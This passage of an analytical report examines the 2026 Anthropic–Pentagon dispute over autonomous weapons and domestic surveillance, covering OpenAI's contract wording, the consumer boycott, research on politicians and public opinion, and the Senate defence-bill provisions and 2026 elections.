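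The blacklisting did not end all dealings between the government and Anthropic. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it was first releasing for defensive cybersecurity work, and briefed senior officials on it. White House staff met Amodei on 17 April to discuss working together. According to news reports around that time, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, was beginning to deploy Mythos. Lin cited this as evidence that officials did not really regard the company as a saboteur. It also suggests that a supplier with a product nobody else can match keeps some bargaining power even after the government has condemned it.

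### Polls on a company's right to refuse

Respondents to polls taken during the dispute generally favoured Anthropic's position. In Morning Consult's survey for ITIF, 67 per cent said that companies have a responsibility to set limits even when the government disagrees, and in its survey for ARI, 66 per cent wanted safeguards. Another poll found 53 per cent in favour of letting companies restrict such uses and 29 per cent against.

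The 53 per cent figure is probably the most useful for judging the dispute, because it concerns what companies may do. Most people think companies should behave well, so they readily agree that a company has a responsibility. Letting a company restrict the armed forces is more contentious, yet respondents still favoured it by 24 points, with nearly a fifth taking neither side. Even so, someone can think both that Anthropic was entitled to refuse and that the Pentagon was entitled to take its business elsewhere. The government's penalties went much further than that, and support for limits does not show what people thought of the penalties.

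These results do not support Hegseth's claim to speak for the American people on this question. The results also can't have caused Anthropic's refusal, because the company rejected the new term in autumn 2025, its chief executive explained his reasons in emails that winter, and the public announcement came one day after the first Morning Consult interviews. At most, Anthropic's leaders could guess that the public would approve. They told the court that dropping the limits would contradict the company's founding purpose.

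Michael suspected a commercial motive and accused Anthropic of using the talks for publicity. The publicity did benefit Anthropic the following weekend. But the company had put billions of dollars of revenue at risk, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to leave quietly, which makes the accusation less plausible.

### OpenAI's contract and the boycott

Hours after Trump and Hegseth announced the penalties on 27 February, OpenAI said it had agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company shared Anthropic's objections to mass domestic surveillance and to weapons that fire without human responsibility. OpenAI nevertheless accepted use for "all lawful purposes", the term Anthropic had refused.

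OpenAI published extracts from its agreement the next day. The Pentagon agreed not to let the AI independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The Pentagon's directive does not always require human control, so the clause forbids only uses that are already forbidden, and the department can change its policy. The surveillance clause also referred to existing laws.

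OpenAI relied more on how it would deliver the service. Its models would run only in the cloud, not on a drone or missile, its own safety software would stay switched on, and its engineers with security clearances would remain involved. If these measures work, they let OpenAI notice or block some uses, which Anthropic could not do under its own arrangement. But they don't cover cloud software that picks targets for a weapon elsewhere or searches through Americans' records.

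In a memo to his staff that leaked in early March, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" and some of the statements about it lies. He ran a rival company and wrote the memo on the day that company lost its largest public customer. He later apologised for the memo's tone.

Many ChatGPT users reacted by deleting the app that weekend. The app analytics company Sensor Tower estimated that American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295 per cent on Saturday 28 February from the day before, compared with a usual daily change of about 9 per cent. Downloads of Claude rose by 51 per cent on the same day, and it reached the top of Apple's American chart of free apps. The organisers of a boycott called QuitGPT soon said that more than 1.5 million people had taken part.

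These figures are less dramatic than they look. An increase of 295 per cent means that nearly four times as many people deleted the app on one Saturday as on the day before, but it doesn't show how many did. QuitGPT's total of 1.5 million included people who had shared a post or signed up on its website, as well as those who had cancelled subscriptions. OpenAI had just reported more than 900 million weekly users worldwide, so if all 1.5 million had left, it would have lost about one user in 600.

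OpenAI nonetheless responded to the reaction within three days. On Monday 2 March Altman announced additions to the agreement and admitted that Friday's announcement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". A company can respond to a threat before it has lost much money, and OpenAI's customers could switch to a similar product in a few minutes. OpenAI was also competing for staff, and the additions did not satisfy all of its employees. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its hardware work, announced her resignation on 7 March and said the company had not thought hard enough about surveillance without judicial oversight and killing without human authorisation.

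At a staff meeting on 3 March, Altman told employees that they had no say in how the military used their work. They might approve of the strikes on Iran and disapprove of the raid on Venezuela, he said, but "You don't get to weigh in on that", according to a partial transcript obtained by CNBC and quoted by Techdirt. On this point he agreed with Hegseth. He had rewritten the contract the day before to reassure his customers.

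### What the new surveillance wording leaves open

The main addition provides that the AI system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". It opens with "consistent with applicable laws" and names the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. In a second sentence, the Pentagon states its understanding that this rules out deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with personal data bought from commercial sources. OpenAI said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, could not use the service without another change to the contract.

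The word "intentionally" leaves a large gap, because much surveillance of Americans is a by-product of something else. Under Section 702 of the 1978 act, agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants and also pick up what Americans write to them, which officials call incidental collection. A government lawyer could argue that using a model to summarise a large batch of these messages is not intentional surveillance of the Americans in it. The contract would normally leave that judgment to the Pentagon, which knows what its analysts intended. OpenAI would have to infer their intent from what its staff and software could detect.

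"Consistent with applicable laws" can be read in two ways. The clause may ban domestic surveillance and cite the laws as reinforcement, in which case it limits the Pentagon more than the law does. Or it may ban only the surveillance that those laws prohibit, in which case it adds nothing to "all lawful purposes". The NSA's phone records programme suggests caution. For years the agency collected records of most Americans' phone calls, which officials regarded as consistent with applicable law under an interpretation of the Patriot Act that the government kept secret. The public learned of the programme in 2013, and two years later an appeals court held that Congress had never authorised it.

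The sentence about commercially bought data is the most valuable addition. Agencies have treated buying such data without a warrant as lawful, so the contract seems to forbid something the law allows, which is the kind of limit Anthropic had wanted. But the sentence applies only to "deliberate" tracking, and it protects citizens, nationals and other "U.S. persons", mainly permanent residents, but not foreign students or tourists. OpenAI made no comparable change to the clause on autonomous weapons. Surveillance may have got the attention because ChatGPT's American users could more easily imagine the military reading their data than targeting them with a drone.

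It is hard to establish exactly what the parties signed. OpenAI said it had agreed the additions with the Pentagon and quoted them on its website, but it published only extracts, not a signed contract. The Pentagon announced agreements with OpenAI and other companies on 1 May, but the evidence that OpenAI's agreement includes the March additions is mainly the company's own account. Outsiders therefore cannot be sure how the additions fit with the other terms, including any clause that decides which terms prevail if they conflict.

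Other suppliers asked for fewer restrictions or got weaker ones. xAI reportedly accepted all lawful uses on classified systems a few days before Hegseth's deadline. Google also accepted any lawful use, with wording on the two disputed uses that lawyers doubted was binding. By May the Pentagon had a group of suppliers that had all accepted the "any lawful use" principle Anthropic rejected, though some had attached softer wording.

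### What customers changed and what they did not

Customers got wording added to OpenAI's military contract within three days, without an election, a court order or a vote in Congress. The sentence on commercial data may prevent a real use if the Pentagon keeps to it, which would make it a modest constraint. But the Pentagon accepted the wording readily, and it gave up little by promising not to spy on Americans intentionally, since it insisted it had no interest in doing so.

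Customers also rewarded Anthropic, though how much is uncertain. The government's lawyers cited the company's reported revenue growth in the spring and its rising valuation as evidence that the label had not harmed it. Lin gave this little weight because her order had been protecting the company since March. Claude was also improving during these months, so not all of the growth came from people who admired the company's stand. But the fear of losing government business did not ruin Anthropic, and other suppliers will have noticed.

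The Pentagon kept demanding that AI companies allow any lawful use of their models despite opposition from customers, employees and poll respondents. Hegseth's order of 9 January remained in force through the boycott, the polls, Lin's ruling and the briefs of former officials. Members of Congress responded with bills, but the Pentagon went ahead with the contracts without waiting for them. Customers can influence a company by leaving it, but ChatGPT's customers had no similar way to influence Hegseth.

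### The four questions

Most Americans polled wanted limits on the two uses and thought companies could set them. Far fewer acted on that view, and they did so by switching chatbots, which takes a few minutes, whereas opponents of police cameras spent months at council meetings. A few employees showed stronger feeling by resigning or signing court briefs.

Hegseth and Trump decided to demand permission for any lawful use and to punish Anthropic for refusing. They had little to fear from public opinion in February, since the congressional elections were eight months away and neither man was a candidate. The government also had other suppliers. Anthropic's leaders risked billions in revenue by refusing, but agreeing would have risked their reputation with staff and customers. OpenAI's leaders stood to gain a contract but lost some goodwill, and the contract wording was the easiest way to recover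 it.

Anthropic has maintained its refusal and remains excluded from Pentagon work under the 2018 law. The government's other penalties were overturned in court, though an appeal could restore them. OpenAI's additions are too recent to judge. Most of the work is on classified networks, so the public might not learn of a breach for years.

The founders' convictions explain Anthropic's refusal better than public opinion does. Its objection to unreliable autonomous weapons was also a practical one that an engineer might make about any product. OpenAI may also have made the additions because it worried about losing staff, and a few days is too short a period to separate the effect of that worry from the effect of the boycott. The Pentagon also had a reason unrelated to public opinion to accept OpenAI's wording readily, because it was in a hurry to show that it could replace Anthropic.

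Anthropic's refusal did constrain the Pentagon, which had to remove a system it valued while it was fighting a war. But the constraint came from a supplier's decision that public opinion had not caused. OpenAI, in the same position and facing the same polls, accepted the terms within hours.

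## Congress, elections and whether leaders follow opinion

Chatbot users could not influence Hegseth, but Congress can, because it funds the Pentagon and can prohibit its activities. Whether members of Congress will use these powers on the public's behalf depends on how closely politicians follow public opinion.

### Experiments on politicians

For *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies* (2020), Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo surveyed nearly ninety current and former members of Israel's parliament, who read about an imaginary crisis in which the country might use force. The researchers told some members, chosen at random, that the public favoured force and told others that the public opposed it. Members who heard that the public was in favour were more willing to use force, and members generally expected a government that defied the public to suffer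 serious political damage.

Public opinion can influence policy through responsiveness, when politicians already in office adjust to what voters want, or through selection, when voters choose candidates who already agree with them. To test selection, researchers asked Israeli and American citizens to judge invented parties and candidates whose policies and backgrounds varied at random. In both countries, security policy mattered about as much as economic and religious policy, and far more than a candidate's gender, race or experience.

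The experiments show that opinion can influence decisions about war, but under conditions that made such influence easy. The legislators learned exactly what the public wanted, and their answers had no consequences for them. The citizens saw each candidate's security policy alongside a few other facts, whereas real voters may never learn what a candidate thinks about autonomous drones. The public is also far more likely to notice an air strike than a clause about software testing.

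### Voters who follow leaders, and leaders who misread voters

Influence also runs from politicians to voters. In *In Time of War* (2009), Adam Berinsky found that Americans' views on wars from the 1940s to Iraq depended heavily on whether party leaders agreed with each other. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Gabriel Lenz used repeated surveys of the same people and found that when a campaign made a policy prominent, voters mostly adopted the position of the politician they already liked, and few changed their vote to match their position. A match between policy and opinion may therefore mean that leaders persuaded the public.

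Leaders can probably influence public opinion on military AI, since many people have no settled view of it. But people also take cues from each other. In *A Bottom-Up Theory of Public Opinion about Foreign Policy* (2017), Joshua Kertzer and Thomas Zeitzoff found that respondents were influenced at least as much by the views of ordinary people like themselves as by the views of politicians.

Politicians who want to follow public opinion may also misjudge it. For *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), David Broockman and Christopher Skovron asked 3,765 American state politicians to estimate opinion in their districts. Politicians in both parties thought their constituents were more conservative than they were, and Republicans were further off. One likely cause is that conservative citizens had been contacting legislators more often.

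Better data may not correct legislators' misperceptions of public opinion. Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter (2021), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, offered 2,346 legislators a website showing what their constituents thought. Only 11 per cent looked at it, and those who did were no more accurate afterwards. If members of Congress learn about military AI mostly from officers, contractors and campaigners, they could overestimate or underestimate public support for it.

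### What the Senate committee wrote

The Anthropic dispute prompted several bills in Congress. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that this was the committee's first attempt to regulate the subject. According to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft's AI provisions largely follow a bill that Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed had introduced two days earlier, and the Republican majority accepted them.

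The draft would require the Pentagon to design and use any autonomous weapons, and any AI that helps choose targets, in a way that leaves commanders with "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". People would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and stop it. The system would need a fail-safe that returns it to manual control, and it would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would have to test it in realistic conditions and log failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in a central repository.

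The Coons–Reed bill (Office of Sen. Coons, 2026) would also require the Pentagon to sort systems by the amount of human judgment they need. Level 1 covers weapons that pose little or no risk to life if they malfunction, and level 2 covers those that pose a moderate or high risk.

It would be illegal for the Pentagon to use AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, to apply lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment", or to monitor people in the United States in certain ways.

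### How much of it is new

Much of the draft restates existing Pentagon policy. The phrase about appropriate levels of human judgment comes from Directive 3000.09, and the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary says the draft "codifies" the department's existing review process. The nuclear ban also matches the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democratic senator, had proposed a ban on using AI for nuclear targeting, which might have restricted the Pentagon more, but the committee left it out.

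Other parts of the draft go further than the directive. They spell out what human responsibility requires, cover decision support used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons, and add the incident repository. Most importantly, Hegseth could not rewrite the draft's requirements, because they would be law.

On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum giving the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and telling officials to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that a provision from Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator and former Navy pilot, would in effect override the memorandum by keeping humans in the decision to kill.

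It is unclear how strong the limit would be. The draft still does not say how much judgment is "appropriate". According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), none of the Senate bills settles how much time and information an operator needs for approval to be meaningful. The draft also does not directly address the directive's waiver for urgent military needs, as Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) note in *The NDAA*, so it is unclear whether the waiver would survive. The Pentagon also wants a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that would do the testing.

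Until 2026, Congress mostly asked the Pentagon for information. The 2024 defence bill required a briefing whenever the Pentagon changed its directive on autonomous weapons, the 2025 bill required yearly reports on lethal autonomous weapons, and the 2026 bill required notice of any waiver within 30 days. These rules let a few committees monitor the Pentagon but do not restrict what it can do.

### The surveillance limits

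Liang found that the committee's draft is less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic senators' bills. But Just Security judges the draft's prohibitions stronger than those in Democratic Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill because it drops her waiver. The two judgments are compatible, since Slotkin's waiver applied only to lethal autonomous weapons and dropping it strengthens the limits on those weapons but not on surveillance.

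Vague wording helps whoever interprets it, which here would usually be the Pentagon's own lawyers. A short ban on monitoring people leaves room to argue that it does not cover incidental collection or data bought from brokers. The sponsors of the Coons–Reed bill had themselves said in their summary, *RAIDA One Pager* (Office of Sen. Coons, 2026), that civil liberties demand "clear, statutory limits" at home.

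Representative Valerie Foushee filed a more specifically worded amendment for the House debate. It treats as risks, but does not ban, identification, tracking, profiling and predictive analytics that raise Fourth Amendment or privacy questions (House Rules Committee, 2026). The Senate draft adds privacy impact assessments. In *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, written for the advocacy group ARI, Rocco counts these among the draft's important steps.

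Americans in the nine-country survey were warier of police AI than of military AI, yet the committee wrote more detailed rules for weapons than for surveillance of Americans. It may have written less about surveillance because other committees handle most surveillance law.

### Rival bills

Senators introduced at least six bills on the subject before or during the committee's work. The table shows what each would add and how much of that is in the committee's draft.

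| Bill | Sponsors | Main rules | In the committee's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act | Coons, Reed | Testing, human oversight, two levels of risk | Most of it |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Kelly | Operators must understand a weapon and its surroundings; records of targeting decisions | Substantial parts |
| AI Guardrails Act | Slotkin | Bans on three uses, with a waiver for lethal autonomous weapons | The same three uses, without the waiver |
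| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act | Schiff | A named commander answers for each engagement; tests with civilians realistically present | A similar rule on the chain of command |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Gillibrand | Audits, reports to Congress, no AI in nuclear targeting | Not the ban on nuclear targeting |
| Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act | Kelly, Cotton | A study of whether AI erodes soldiers' skills | Yes |

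Tom Cotton is the only Republican in the list. In the House, Don Beyer, a Democrat, introduced a bill on human command responsibility.

The defense secretary could use Slotkin's waiver only in extraordinary circumstances and only if the weapon made no more errors than trained people doing the same job. Respondents in the survey experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka were much more willing to accept an autonomous drone on similar terms. But the Pentagon would presumably measure the error rates itself, and arms-control experts told Responsible Statecraft, for its article *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*, that the Slotkin and Gillibrand bills could be weakened by their exceptions.

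All six bills leave most decision support legal, including bulk image analysis, suggested targets and recommended strikes, subject to rules on testing and oversight. None of them limits the pace of a campaign like the one in Iran. This also fits public opinion, since most respondents to the nine-country survey accepted AI that identifies targets.

### Votes that were about something else

Lawmakers rarely had to vote on military AI as a separate issue. In March 2026 Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, proposed an amendment in response to the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, citing the danger of mass surveillance and autonomous killing. The House Financial Services Committee rejected it 25 to 16, according to Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026).

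The other votes were on the whole defence bill. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version by 44 to 12 in June, MeriTalk reported, but the full House passed the bill by only 216 to 212 in July. Most Democrats had turned against it because of the war in Iran, the bill's total of more than $1 trillion and some conservative amendments, according to E&E News' *House passes NDAA with energy, minerals language*.

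The Senate committee approved its draft by 18 to 9. Kelly voted against it, although it contained his provision, and said Congress could not write the administration "another blank check". On 14 July a motion to begin debate won 50 votes to 46 in the Senate but needed 60 (LegiScan, *US SB4784*, 2026). Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, cited Iran and the level of spending, according to MeriTalk.

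Voters could learn almost nothing from these votes about where a senator stood on autonomous weapons. Democrats who wanted limits voted against the bill that contained them, and Republicans who may not have cared about the limits voted for it. The Senate committee also worked in closed session. Voters cannot reward or punish positions they cannot see, which weakens politicians' main reason to respond to them.

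### What remained in December

The House version was weaker from the start. It would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and give the Pentagon a year to update Directive 3000.09 with rules on human responsibility, testing and human intervention. It would leave the content of those rules largely to the department. The 90 days in Trump's memorandum would run out long before the update was due, so the Pentagon could finish its own rewrite first.

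In October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to put robust limits into the final bill. The full Senate apparently never passed a version. On 9 December, when negotiators were close to finishing, Anadolu's *US lawmakers set to drop controversial Israel defense integration plan* reported that they were working from the Senate committee's bill and the House-passed bill.

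The House Rules Committee's *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, appears to be the negotiated version of the bill. Its research provisions would set autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface ships and create test corridors for small drones. It was still unclear that week whether the text kept the Senate's rules on human judgment, nuclear launch and surveillance. The incident register was the most likely to survive, because both chambers' versions contained one. Congress had not yet enacted the bill, so the limits that senators proposed in June were still proposals.

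### The November 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November by wide margins. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* describes AI as a newly prominent issue that candidates of both parties campaigned on. They talked about lost jobs, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots, none of which concerns weapons or surveillance.

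Voters were decisive when they could vote directly on an AI question. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states, and voters sided against the data centres in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Data centres have the features that made licence-plate cameras vulnerable. Residents can see the building, they see the cost in their electricity bills, and a local vote can stop the project. Proposals on data centres were less successful in Congress, where the House Armed Services Committee had rejected Democratic amendments on the subject in June, according to E&E News' *House panel rejects data center, offshore drilling amendments to NDAA*.

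The newsletter Transformer concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and the ballot measures. It also found that campaign groups favouring AI safety did well and the industry's groups did badly. This is weak evidence about opinion on AI, because the safety groups may have backed candidates who would have won anyway in a strongly Democratic year.

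The result could still change military policy. Democrats wrote most of the 2026 bills, and from January 2027 they will control the committees that write the next defence bill, though Trump can veto it. Republicans will also lose the power to pass reconciliation bills on their own, which is how the Pentagon had planned to get nearly all of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group's money. This is a kind of selection, but it is partly accidental, because many people who voted for a Democrat over the war in Iran or the price of petrol also chose, without much thought, a legislator more likely to want limits on autonomous weapons.

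### The four questions

Most Americans wanted limits on autonomous weapons and AI surveillance, and Defense One (2026) noted in its report on Gillibrand's bill that Americans distrust AI more than people in other countries do. But the issue had low salience. The 2026 campaigns focused on uses of AI that affect jobs, household bills and children, and there is little sign that anyone lost a seat over a military use.

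The armed services committees made the decisions on the bill, which Trump would then sign or veto. Senators risked little by ignoring public opinion on this subject. Following it was also low-risk, because their draft endorses the Pentagon's wider use of AI and would authorise a new command for robotic systems.

The committee approved a draft that had not become law six months later. Even if the final act leaves it out, the next Congress will have a text that Republicans on the committee have already accepted.

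Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Georgia, told O'Shaughnessy and Oyer that Congress was responding to "a public and allied concern". The timing suggests that public concern was not the main cause. Polls had found majorities or pluralities of Americans against autonomous weapons since 2013, but the committee did not act until 2026, when the Pentagon punished Anthropic, demanded that its suppliers permit any lawful use and prepared to rewrite its own directive. In his statement on introducing the bill, Coons attacked the threats against American companies and warned that they would help China (Office of Sen. Coons, 2026). Senators were also defending Congress's authority against a president who had gone to war without its consent.

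Opinion probably had more to do with which limits they chose. Two of the three banned uses are the ones that Anthropic refused to allow and that pollsters asked about in February and March. A senator could be confident that few voters would object to banning either one.
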